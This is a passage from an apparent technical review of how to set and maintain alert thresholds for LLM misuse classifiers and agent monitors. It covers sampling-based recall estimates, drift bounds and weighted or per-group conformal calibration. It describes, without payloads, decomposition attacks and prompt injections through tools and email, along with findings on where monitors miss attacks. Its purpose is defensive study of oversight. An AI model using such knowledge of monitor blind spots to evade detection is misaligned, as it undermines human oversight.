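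Alfano and colleagues also used an LLM as judge, but gave it far more computation per label than the monitors had. The judge divided each trace into chunks, such as a single request or action, and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each. It gave no label to chunks whose answers allowed more than one verdict, and the evaluation excluded them. Leaving these out probably makes recall look higher than it would be in use. The judge also made mistakes that made the probe look worse than it was. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the probe's apparent false alarms in harmful traces, many seemed to contain real misuse.

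Measured recall depends on the unit counted as well as on the label. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful traces, but a trace counts as caught if an alert occurs anywhere in it, even on a harmless part. Counted by chunk, recall was 65.0%. Recall also varied with the source of the traces, from 92.1% on synthetic ones to 72.7% on deployment data, which should be closer to an operator's own traffic.

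An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Alfano and colleagues tested the probe at the looser 5% setting by replaying attacks that had already succeeded against the model. The probe flagged about 93% of them, but it missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 77 harmful goals the attackers had achieved. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so they had not been trying to avoid it.

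#### Whether the alert comes in time

An alert can correctly flag an attack but come too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts to measure this. It covers decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and prompt injections, in which text from a tool or web page gives the agent a harmful instruction. They define a harm window for each attack, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls inside the window.

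The results below are for Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, with a false-positive budget of 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: in time | Injection: caught | Injection: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action, from the current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Overall intent, from the whole history | 95.6% | 16.6% | none within budget | none within budget |
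| Agent's action, from the whole history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Agent's action, from extracted passages | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged overall intent had the highest recall on decomposition attacks but the worst timing. It could not meet the alert budget on injections because even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. The harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had refused to follow them.

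Nearly all the badly timed alerts on decomposition attacks came too early, often on preparatory steps. Counting alerts up to four messages before the window as in time raised the in-time share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors examined. An early alert does no harm if a reviewer reads the transcript the next day, but if it stops the agent, it may interrupt a user who has not yet done anything wrong. The in-time figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for evaluation. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the in-time share on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

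Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on copies of the harmful transcripts, changed so that the agent refused as soon as it was about to do something harmful. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, far more than the 10% budget.

### Estimating what the classifier missed

Benchmarks cannot show how much misuse in the operator's own traffic scores below the threshold. For that, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged conversations and weight each harmful one by the inverse of its sampling rate:

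estimated misses = harmful cases in the sample × (unflagged conversations / sample size).

If reviewers read one in every 1,000 unflagged conversations and find three harmful ones, they can estimate that the classifier missed about 3,000. The estimated recall is the number of harmful conversations caught divided by the number caught plus the estimated number missed.

The sample must be large when misuse is rare. To have a 95% chance of including at least one miss, it needs about 3/*r* conversations, where *r* is the share of unflagged traffic that is harmful. In the opening example, a classifier with 80% recall misses 20 harmful conversations among 9,990,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 500,000. Reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. At two minutes each, that would take the whole team of 42 about 150 days. If misuse were as common as one conversation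 in 1,000 and recall were still 80%, a sample of about 15,000 would be enough.

A sample with no misuse is weak evidence for the same reason. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find none that are harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of unflagged conversations is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That allows almost 3,000 misses a day, so if the classifier catches 80 harmful conversations a day, its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

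Reviewers' errors also matter more as misuse becomes rarer. In this example, a reviewer who wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful would produce 50 false finds for every real one. A second person should therefore check every find before anyone multiplies it by a large weight. A stronger classifier could read a much larger sample than people can, but the result would again measure agreement with that classifier.

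The operator can learn more from the same effort by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. Raising the budget from 0.1% to 1% would add 90,000 alerts a day. Suppose reviewers spend a tenth of their time reading 900 of those conversations and 100 of the remaining 9.9 million each day. If 15 of the 20 daily misses are among the 90,000, reviewers will find about 15 in 100 days. Each one found represents 100 misses, so the estimate is 15 misses a day, with a standard error of about a quarter of that. Reviewers will almost certainly find no misses among the 9.9 million, and the upper limit there remains near 3,000 a day. The operator therefore gets a usable estimate of what a larger budget would catch, but still a very poor estimate of total recall.

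### When to raise the budget

The case for a firm budget is partly practical. Reviewers who receive more alerts than they can read will rush or leave some unread, and the operator loses control over which misuse goes unexamined. Each false alert can also deny a legitimate user an answer or reduce their privacy. These harms are certain, while a lower threshold helps only if there is more misuse to catch, and there may not be.

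The argument against basing the budget on staffing is that it then depends on how many reviewers the company hired, not on how much harm the next alert would prevent. A team can keep up with its queue even if it sees hardly any of the misuse. Bista and colleagues found GPT-4o's loss of recall on phishing and spam unacceptable, even though its threshold was well within the false-positive limit.

The severity of potential misuse can justify a much larger alert budget. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a release in which Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives on biology questions because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Requests that the classifiers blocked went to a less capable model. This disrupts a legitimate biologist's work less than an outright refusal, though Anthropic expected users to find it frustrating.

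The best evidence for raising a budget is harmful conversations that reviewers find just below the threshold. In the sampling example, the 90,000 extra alerts would contain 15 harmful conversations, or one in 6,000. Reviewers would need 200 hours to find each one. Few operators would spend that long to catch an ordinary scam, but many would to catch someone getting serious help with a biological weapon. If an automated second check cost one cent per conversation, it could screen the extra alerts for $900 a day and pass only the worst to reviewers. Any harmful conversations it missed would reduce the gain, so the operator would have to measure recall for both stages together.

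Before accepting more alerts, the operator should check whether another classifier would catch as much misuse within the current budget. In the web-attack study, Jev at a 0.1% budget caught more attacks from each of the three main families than Clef-flash did with a budget fifty times larger (5%), and the two models cost about the same per request. The operator should also consider another classifier when investigators find misuse that scored far below the threshold, since no practical increase in the number of alerts would catch it.

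## What happens to the guarantee when traffic drifts or new users arrive?

The rank argument requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. July's traffic never matches June's exactly, so an operator needs to know how far the alert rate can move. That depends on which part of the traffic changed and on whether the budget caps all alerts or only false ones.

### Which changes break which cap

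| Change | Cap on the alert rate | Cap on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic shifts to other topics or languages | At risk | At risk |
| New customers or products | At risk | At risk |
| More misuse, or misuse that is easier to detect | At risk | Holds |
| Less misuse, or better disguised misuse | Holds | Holds |
| A new version of the classifier or the monitored model | At risk | At risk |

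The false-positive rate is measured only on harmless traffic, so a change in misuse cannot raise it. The example service handles 10 million conversations and produces 10,000 alerts a day. If a fraud campaign adds 10,000 harmful conversations and the classifier catches 80% of them, reviewers get 18,000 alerts, while the false-positive rate stays at 0.0992%. If misuse becomes better disguised, alerts fall slightly and both caps hold, but recall falls too.

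Changes in harmless traffic threaten both caps. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) calibrated trained phishing classifiers to flag 1% of the legitimate email in older public collections, then ran them on a collection from 2025, where they flagged 20.2% to 22.9%. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Even a threshold set above the score of every legitimate email in the validation data flagged 8.9%. Bista and colleagues had seen the false-alarm rate rise to only about double a 1% budget between two older collections, so the size of the overshoot depends heavily on the data.

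The classifiers of Hakim and colleagues still ranked phishing above legitimate mail, and thresholds chosen on the new mail separated the two well. Rewriting the phishing with language models did not push any method materially over budget, which leaves the change in legitimate mail as the cause of the overruns. A detector that scored emails only by their resemblance to known phishing flagged 5.4%, which was much better but still five times the budget.

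A new version of the classifier scores the same text differently, so the guarantee no longer applies to the old threshold even if the traffic stays the same. An operator who has kept the calibration texts can rescore them with the new version and set the threshold at the same rank. An update to the monitored model takes more work because it changes the activations that a probe reads and the answers that an output classifier scores. The operator has to run the saved prompts through the new model before rescoring. Users may also ask a more capable model for different things, which the saved prompts won't reflect.

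Operators can detect a change in the alert rate by counting alerts, but a rise in the false-positive rate is harder to notice because production safety systems rarely get labels in real time (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*).

### Two bounds on the new rate

Let *P* be the distribution of the calibration traffic, *Q* that of the new traffic, and *D* the total variation distance between them, the most by which the probability of any event can differ. A score *S* above the threshold *t* is such an event, so

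*Q*(*S* > *t*) ≤ *P*(*S* > *t*) + *D*.

The inequality holds for every threshold, so it also holds on average over calibration sets. A conformal threshold with budget *a* therefore has an average alert rate of at most *a* + *D* on the new traffic.

This bound is almost useless for small budgets. A distance of *D* = 0.01 raises the cap from 0.1% to 1.1%, or from 10,000 alerts a day to 110,000. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the 1% of traffic that changed might all score above the threshold. To be sure that a 0.1% rate will at most double, the operator would have to know that *D* is at most 0.001.

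The density ratio gives a bound that scales with the budget. This ratio is the number of times more common a kind of case is in the new traffic than in the calibration traffic. The new alert rate is exactly

old alert rate × average density ratio among the cases flagged in the old traffic,

provided the new traffic contains nothing that was impossible in the old. If the ratio never exceeds *B* above the threshold, then

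*Q*(*S* > *t*) ≤ *B* × *P*(*S* > *t*).

With *B* = 2, a rate of 0.1% becomes at most 0.2%. Traffic can change a lot within that limit. If half of the old traffic disappeared and the other half doubled, the total variation distance would be 0.5, but the alert rate would at most double.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the largest density ratio, *B*, can also be misleading. In its example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of the new traffic, so *B* = 21. With a 5% budget, the density-ratio bound is 105%, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. But the total variation distance is only about 0.01, so the rate cannot exceed 6%. Pournaderi recommends averaging the ratio over the 5% of new traffic where it is highest, which gives 5.2.

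The same small group is a more serious problem when the budget is also small. At a budget of 0.1%, it could supply half of the alerts in the calibration data, and its growth could then raise the alert rate to 1.1%.

### Only the highest scores count

Both bounds can be applied to the scores instead of the text, because alerts depend only on the score. If users switch from asking about cooking to asking about gardening, the text changes substantially, but a classifier for biological weapons may give both topics the same low scores. Even large changes in the scores don't affect the alert rate if they all happen below the threshold.

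Changes that look small across the whole range of scores can have a large effect on the highest scores. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold set for the old traffic.

| Change in the scores | Total variation distance | A 5% rate becomes | A 0.1% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 0.20 | 12.6% | 0.48% |
| Standard deviation grows by 10% | 0.05 | 6.7% | 0.25% |

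The wider spread raises a 5% alert rate by about a third but multiplies a 0.1% rate by two and a half. A threshold tested at a 5% budget can therefore look much more stable than it would be at 0.1%. The average score does not change in the second row, so a chart of average scores would not show the problem.

### What holds without exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on one another. For each calibration case *i*, imagine swapping its score with the new one, and let *d*ᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole list of scores before and after the swap. Then

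chance of an alert ≤ *a* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + ... + *d*ₙ) / (*n* + 1).

If the scores are exchangeable, no swap changes their joint distribution, so the ordinary cap applies. If the cases are independent, each *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case *i* and the new case.

This bound also applies when traffic was already drifting while the calibration set was collected. Suppose an operator calibrates on the last 30 days, with the same number of independent cases from each day, and the distance from today's traffic grows by 0.0002 with each day back. The average distance is then 0.0031, which raises a cap of 0.1% to 0.72%. Drift of two conversations in 10,000 per day therefore makes the guaranteed cap about seven times higher, although the actual alert rate may barely change.

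Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an added term is a poor fit for very small targets, and they prove a second bound that multiplies instead. Suppose the cases are independent, and each calibration case has a probability of at least 1 − *e* of coming from the same distribution as the new case. With probability *e* it can come from anywhere. The cap then becomes

*a* / (1 − *e*),

which is the density-ratio bound with *B* = 1/(1 − *e*). If customers who sent 10% of the calibration traffic have since left, a cap of 0.1% rises only to 0.111%.

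The same formula gives no protection when new customers arrive. If even 1% of new traffic is of a kind the calibration set could not have contained, no value of *e* below 1 satisfies the condition. Barber and colleagues say no method can guarantee its error rate on a wholly new distribution without further assumptions. Their theory also gives no way to predict whether the rate will rise or fall, and a fall could mean the classifier is missing misuse it once caught.

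"Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability" tests the standard conformal method on prediction intervals, where a miss corresponds to an alert. With a target of 10%, intervals for the electricity transferred between two Australian states missed 14.8% of the time. After a random shuffle of the same data, which makes them exchangeable, the rate was 10.1%, so the order in time caused the excess. In another test, intervals calibrated on American counties in the Eastern time zone missed 25.7% of the time when predicting changes in the vote elsewhere.

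### When new users arrive

Suppose a service with a cyber-misuse classifier signs up several security firms. The firms send 10% of all traffic, and the classifier flags 1% of their conversations, compared with 0.1% of everyone else's. The total alert rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%.

The review team's workload has nearly doubled, and new users are ten times as likely as others to trigger an alert. Their effect on the total number of alerts depends on how much traffic they send.

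| Newcomers' share of traffic | Total alert rate | Newcomers' share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.55% | 91% |

A tenfold difference between groups is plausible for this kind of classifier. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Experts chose those questions to be difficult, so the rate on a real security firm's traffic would probably be lower.

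Recalibrating on the combined traffic brings the overall alert rate back to the 0.1% budget, but it doesn't make the two groups' rates equal. If both rates fell in proportion, the classifier would flag 0.053% of the established users' conversations and 0.53% of the newcomers', and the newcomers' conversations would still account for 53% of the alerts.

Whether this is unfair depends on why the newcomers score higher, which the operator can't tell from the alert rate alone. More alerts are appropriate if the newcomers commit more misuse, but if they only use the vocabulary of a sensitive profession, the operator has shifted most of the burden of false alarms onto people who did nothing wrong.

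### Telling a shift from bad luck

A threshold can exceed its budget by chance, so a single bad result doesn't prove that the traffic has changed. Gao's audit of activation monitors addressed this in four settings. Gao counted independent units, such as whole requests or security cases, instead of rows of data. Gao then fixed thresholds that should keep false alarms within 5% or 10% for 95% of calibration sets, before applying them to separate test cases. The table gives the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

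| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Calibration cases | False alarms, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | An input is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

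AgentDojo tests tool-using agents on tasks where some of the text they read contains an attacker's instruction. Gao ran the agent up to ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if any safe run scored above the threshold. At the 10% budget, the activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases. The monitor that used visible text and the one that combined it with activations each raised false alarms on 15 cases (20.0%).

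The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so an exchangeable case would have had about a 5% chance of exceeding it, and 75 such cases would have produced about four alarms on average. Gao calculated a 0.17% chance of 14 or more alarms, using the beta-binomial distribution to account for luck in both the calibration and the test cases. The audit included 18 comparable results across three main monitors, two budgets and the three settings with usable thresholds. Multiplying the chance by 18 to account for the number of results still gives only about 3%.

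Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though perhaps a slightly better one than the figure suggests, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. Several cases can share the same user task, and calibration and test used different tasks. The overshoot also depended on what Gao counted. When Gao counted only one run per case and set a new threshold, the false alarm rate was 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the combined one. Gao did that analysis after the main results, and it had only 34 safe test cases.

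The monitors stayed within the budget but caught few unsafe cases. At the 5% budget, the activation and text monitors each caught two of the 38 cases with an unsafe run, and the combined monitor caught one. A secondary monitor that averaged activations over the whole request caught none, despite an AUROC of 0.92. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labelled the test as having too little support. Averages also hid differences between groups. The text monitor's two false alarms at the 5% budget were 2.7% of all safe cases, but both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where they were 14.3% of safe cases.

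The fourth setting had too few calibration cases to set a threshold, so it says nothing about how well one would have transferred.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found a larger failure with DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares an email agent's reply with the emails it retrieved. Close resemblance can mean that the agent is passing on an injected instruction, but it can also mean that a user asked the agent to quote or reuse text. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two agent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate replies from each. The rule allowed three alerts but produced none, so at least the four highest scores must have been tied. A conformal threshold for a 2% budget would have been the same.

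Xiao then applied the thresholds to 192 legitimate replies from each model, using new request templates and source emails in new formats. The classifier flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). If the new replies had been exchangeable with the old ones, each would have had at most a 1 in 193 chance of raising an alert.

The 192 replies in each half came from only 24 templates, with eight replies per template, so they were not independent. Sol's 69 alerts must have come from at least nine templates. If Xiao had divided the 48 templates at random, the chance that the nine highest-scoring ones would all fall in the test half would be less than one in 1,000. Luna's 15 alerts could have come from as few as two templates, and the chance that the two highest-scoring ones would both fall in the test half would be about one in four. Bad luck in the choice of templates could explain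 Luna's result but is very unlikely to explain Sol's.

Because the templates and email formats changed together, the experiment can't show which change was responsible. In an earlier run, where calibration and test shared their templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts, but it also caught none of Luna's 13 replies that carried a working injected instruction. In the main experiment, the calibrated threshold caught one of 19, compared with 11 at the classifier's lower default threshold, and still didn't keep false alerts within the budget.

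### How close these tests come to production

These experiments show that a threshold can far exceed its budget while the classifier still ranks cases well. They don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Xiao made half of the legitimate tasks quotation or template reuse, which are hard for a classifier based on resemblance. Real email may contain far less of either. Gao studied one 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo with one kind of attack. Both tests changed the tasks abruptly, which resembles a product launch more than ordinary week-to-week drift.

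Kramár and colleagues came closer to production by including real user traffic. The harmless prompts they used to choose thresholds were short and unrelated to coding. They then tested the probes on short coding requests and on very long synthetic prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to harmless coding requests.

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
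|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average over a ten-token window (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, after training on weighted averages | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, with 20 sets of weights | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |

A probe that takes the highest score among 900,000 tokens has many more chances to exceed the threshold, which probably explains much of the increase. The probe that averaged over all tokens kept its false-positive rate at zero but missed 88% of the long attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes the average over so many tokens. An operator watching only the number of alerts would not have noticed the problem. The selected probe handled the change well, so the choice of classifier can matter more than the choice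 of threshold.

Production figures from Anthropic are more reassuring. The two classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues had calibrated on public ChatGPT conversations both stayed within their budget on real Claude traffic. A few such results are not a guarantee either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of malicious-prompt classifiers, warns that production traffic can drift in ways that tests across several datasets do not reveal.

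None of these measurements tracks a fixed threshold from week to week, and an operator would need that record to decide how often to recalibrate. The operator could build it with little effort by continuing to check traffic against old thresholds after replacing them, without acting on the extra alerts.

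## Can reweighting or separate thresholds restore the guarantee for new users?

When the mix of users changes, the old calibration set may still contain the right kinds of cases, but in the wrong proportions. An operator can correct the proportions by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common, or can set a separate threshold for each group of users so that the proportions no longer matter. Both methods need calibration cases from every group they cover, so neither works for a group that has just arrived.

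### Weighted conformal thresholds

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas proposed weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to its density ratio, and the new case gets a weight *w* in the same way. The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which

(weight of calibration scores above the threshold + *w*) / (weight of all calibration scores + *w*) ≤ *a*.

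If all weights are equal, the weighted threshold is the ordinary conformal threshold. The proof adapts the rank argument. If we saw all *n* + 1 cases without knowing which was new, each would be equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. After a shift, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its density ratio, so a case of a kind that is now five times as common gets five times the weight. The new case therefore has a probability of at most *a* of being among the top scores that together hold a share *a* of the weight.

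Suppose the alert budget is 0.1%, and 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the calibration set come from security firms. Security firms' share of traffic then rises from 10% to 50%.

| | General customers | Security firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration conversations | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Weight of each | 50/90 = 0.56 | 50/10 = 5 | |
| Scores above the old threshold | 45 | 54 | 99 |
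| Their weight | 25 | 270 | 295 |
| Scores above the weighted threshold | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| Their weight | 10 | 85 | 95 |

The old threshold would flag about 0.295% of the new traffic, nearly three times the 0.1% budget. The weighted threshold is higher. For a new conversation from a security firm, the calibration conversations that score above the threshold have a combined weight of 95. The new conversation's own weight of 5 brings the sum to 100, just under the limit of 100.005 (0.1% of the total weight, 100,005). A general customer's conversation adds only 0.56, so its threshold can be slightly lower.

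The guarantee depends on three conditions. The first is that cases with the same features must score as they did before. If the weights depend only on customer type, security firms must still send conversations that score like their old ones. If the weights depend on the full text, a fixed classifier always meets this condition, but the operator has to know how much more or less common every possible text has become. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* suggests basing the weights on a simpler variable when that variable accounts for the whole change in traffic.

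The operator must also know the density ratios, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels out. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) applies conformal methods to malicious LLM prompts, and its extension to shifted data still assumes that the shift is known. The calibration traffic must also contain every kind of case that now occurs, because reweighting can't make up for a kind that has no calibration scores.

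An operator who wants to cap the total alert rate often doesn't need weights, because recent traffic can serve as a new calibration set without labels. Weighting is more useful for a false-positive budget when people have already confirmed which old cases are harmless and checking new ones would be slow. The weights should then compare old and new shares of harmless traffic. Weighting can also help before traffic changes, for example when the operator knows next month's customer mix from new contracts.

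### How large weights use up the tail

Weighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. In the example, the effective sample size falls from 100,000 to 36,000, using the earlier formula for traffic dominated by a few clients (one over the sum of the squared weights, when the weights add up to 1). The threshold is less precise than it would be with 36,000 equally weighted scores, because the heavily weighted security firms supply many of the highest scores. Applying the formula only to the 35 scores above the weighted threshold gives an effective sample size of 21, compared with 99 scores above the ordinary threshold. The typical calibration error therefore rises from about 10% of the budget to about 22%.

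Tibshirani and colleagues saw the same loss of precision in tests on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a known shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target error rate of 10%. The average error rate was 17.8% with the ordinary method and 9.2% with the weighted method. The weighted results varied more from run to run than results without a shift, and almost exactly as much as results from an unweighted calibration set cut down to the effective sample size.

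A small budget runs out much sooner than a 10% one. The next table uses a 0.1% budget and 10,000 calibration conversations, 100 of them from security firms. The last column shows how many of the firms' calibration scores can exceed the threshold applied to a new conversation from a firm, if no general customers' scores exceed it.

| Firms' share of traffic now | Weight of a firm's conversation | Effective sample size | Firms' scores allowed above the threshold |
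|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 2% | 2 | 9,900 | 4 |
| 5% | 5 | 8,600 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 2,200 | No usable threshold |

In the last row, the new conversation's own weight is more than 0.1% of the total, so the classifier can't flag any conversation from a security firm, whatever its score. The cap holds, but the fastest-growing group is unmonitored. If the calibration weights average 1, a new case of weight *w* needs at least 999*w* calibration cases to have a usable threshold at this budget. The effective sample size is a poor warning sign, because it is still 5,500 when the threshold has reached the highest score in the calibration set.

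### When the operator has to estimate the weights

If no simple label captures how the traffic changed, the operator can train another classifier to tell old cases from new ones. With equally many of each, a case that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being new has a density ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This worked well for Tibshirani and colleagues, whose data had five input variables. The average error rate was 9.0% with estimated weights and 9.2% with the true ones.

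Text has far more dimensions. Leong tested the method on four safety classifiers, using their embeddings, which represent each prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. In Leong's design, a drift alarm triggers the reweighting. The system then gives each prompt a set of possible labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. This target differs from an alert budget, but the weights work the same way.

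For three of the four classifiers, the estimated weights collapsed to a single value on every shift tested. The model used to distinguish old from new prompts separated them perfectly, giving every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 for stability, so all 300 calibration prompts received a weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, reweighting changed nothing, and the effective sample size was about 300 out of 300. An operator who checked only the effective sample size would have missed the failure.

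The separating model can find a difference between old and new traffic even when none exists. When Leong randomly split one classifier's ordinary traffic into "old" and "new", the model distinguished the halves with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on but did no better than chance on others. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped the two larger classifiers on one of the shifts, the sudden arrival of jailbreak prompts from public collections. For Llama Guard, the share of prompts whose label set included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. For ShieldGemma, the share was 69.0% without weighting, 76.5% with weights based on the full embeddings, and 89.5% with weights based on the compressed ones. The benefit depended on the number of dimensions, as ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 and both classifiers' weights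 did at 128.

Leong lists several reasons for caution. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the labels changed along with the text, which breaks the first condition for weighting. Leong gave every new prompt a weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio, so the finite-sample guarantee does not apply. That choice alone raised the threshold slightly when the other weights collapsed, and probably explains some of the small gains in those cases. Leong also did not measure how often the label sets became too broad to be useful. With only 300 calibration prompts and a 10% error target, the experiment is weak evidence about a 0.1% alert budget.

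Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, found a related failure in network traffic. Li randomly altered features such as packet counts and durations, then estimated weights from those features alone. The label sets were meant to include the correct label 95% of the time. Weighting raised the actual rate from 85% to 90% on one dataset, left it at 39% on another, and raised it from 9% to 51% on a third. At a higher level of alteration, three repeated runs on the third dataset gave 16%, 64% and 73%. Li attributes the failure to the old and altered traffic barely overlapping, which gave a few calibration cases nearly all the weight. Leong's limits on the weights may have hidden the same problem by making the weights equal.

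Small errors in the weights matter more when the budget is small. In 2021, Lei and Candès proved a general bound that adds half the average absolute error in the weights to the cap. If the average weight is 1 and the average error is 0.01, a cap of 0.1% rises to 0.6%.

Known groups avoid most of this difficulty, because the operator only has to count them. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study weights that depend only on a case's group. They leave out the new case's own weight, which gives everyone the same threshold, and prove that the cap rises by at most the largest value of

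group's share of new traffic / group's number of calibration cases.

In the example with 10,000 calibration conversations from security firms, the cap rises by 50%/10,000, from 0.1% to 0.105%. With 100 conversations from a group that now sends 10% of traffic, the cap doubles to 0.2%. Estimating the shares from *m* new conversations adds at most 1/(*m* + 1). Bhattacharyya and Barber show by simulation that one badly sampled group can do nearly as much damage as if all groups were badly sampled, but they had to place that group's scores right at the threshold to get this result. They expect average group size to matter more in practice.

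### A separate threshold for each group

Weighting controls the overall alert rate, but one group can still receive most of the alerts. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) describes a test on handwritten digits in which the overall error rate was close to the 5% target, but the rate was 11.7% for the digit 5 and below 1% for 0.

The remedy is Mondrian calibration, which sets each group's threshold from that group's own calibration cases, as Rahman and colleagues did for the roles in tool calls. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that the cap then holds within every group. It therefore also holds for any mixture of the groups, and the operator doesn't need to estimate density ratios. Vovk also allows a different budget for each group, which is useful when a false alert does more harm in some groups than in others.

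In Li's intrusion-detection study, separate thresholds greatly improved coverage for the worst-covered class of traffic. With a single threshold, the label sets included the correct class nearly 95% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the worst class on one dataset and 60% on another. Separate thresholds raised the worst-class figures to 98% and 94%, whereas adding calibration data without separating the classes had not helped. On the first dataset, the label sets also became noticeably larger. The groups were types of network traffic rather than types of customers, and the target was 20 to 50 times looser than a small alert budget. The study therefore shows that the method can work but gives little indication of how many alerts it would save an LLM provider.

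The main drawback of separate thresholds is the amount of data they need. At a 0.1% budget, each group needs at least 999 calibration cases, so fifty groups need about 50,000 even if they are all the same size. When there are many small groups, Bhattacharyya and Barber's weights still protect the overall budget, but most groups would have too few cases to set their own thresholds.

A group's cap also may not hold for smaller groups inside it, and dividing groups ever more finely does not solve this. Vovk proves that no method can give an exact guarantee for every individual input and still be useful when inputs rarely repeat. For example, if every text had at most a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, that limit would also apply to the most blatant request for help with a weapon.

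### Groups that overlap

A single conversation can be in German, arrive through the API and come from a security firm. Ten languages, five products and eight industries make 400 combinations, which would need about 400,000 calibration cases even if all were equally common. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an earlier approach that gives a case in several groups the most conservative result among them. For alerts, that means using the highest of the groups' thresholds, which keeps every group within its cap but can miss more misuse.

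In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) instead set each conversation's threshold by summing adjustments for the groups it belongs to. This example has 23 adjustments, one for each language, product and industry. They choose the adjustments by quantile regression, which penalises each score by its distance from its threshold, multiplied by 1 − *a* if the score is above and by *a* if it is below. At a budget of 0.1%, one unit of distance above the threshold therefore adds as much to the penalty as 999 units below. The total penalty is lowest when about 0.1% of the scores in every group lie above their thresholds, because if a group's share were further from 0.1%, changing its adjustment would reduce the penalty.

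The new case takes part in the regression along with the calibration cases, which makes it exchangeable with them and gives an exact cap for each group. If scores have no ties, a group's alert rate is also at least

*a* − number of groups / [(*n* + 1) × group's share of traffic].

With 23 groups, a group needs about 230,000 calibration conversations before this formula guarantees that the classifier uses at least 90% of a 0.1% budget. With fewer, the cap still holds, but the classifier may flag much less than the budget allows.

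Fitting the regression once and reusing it would take less computation than refitting it for every conversation. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, however, this simpler version clearly exceeded its error target when there was one adjustment for every 10 or 20 calibration cases. With a 0.1% budget, the data are scarcer than the ratio of calibration cases to adjustments suggests, because only about 100 of 100,000 conversations score above the threshold, or about four for each of the 23 adjustments.

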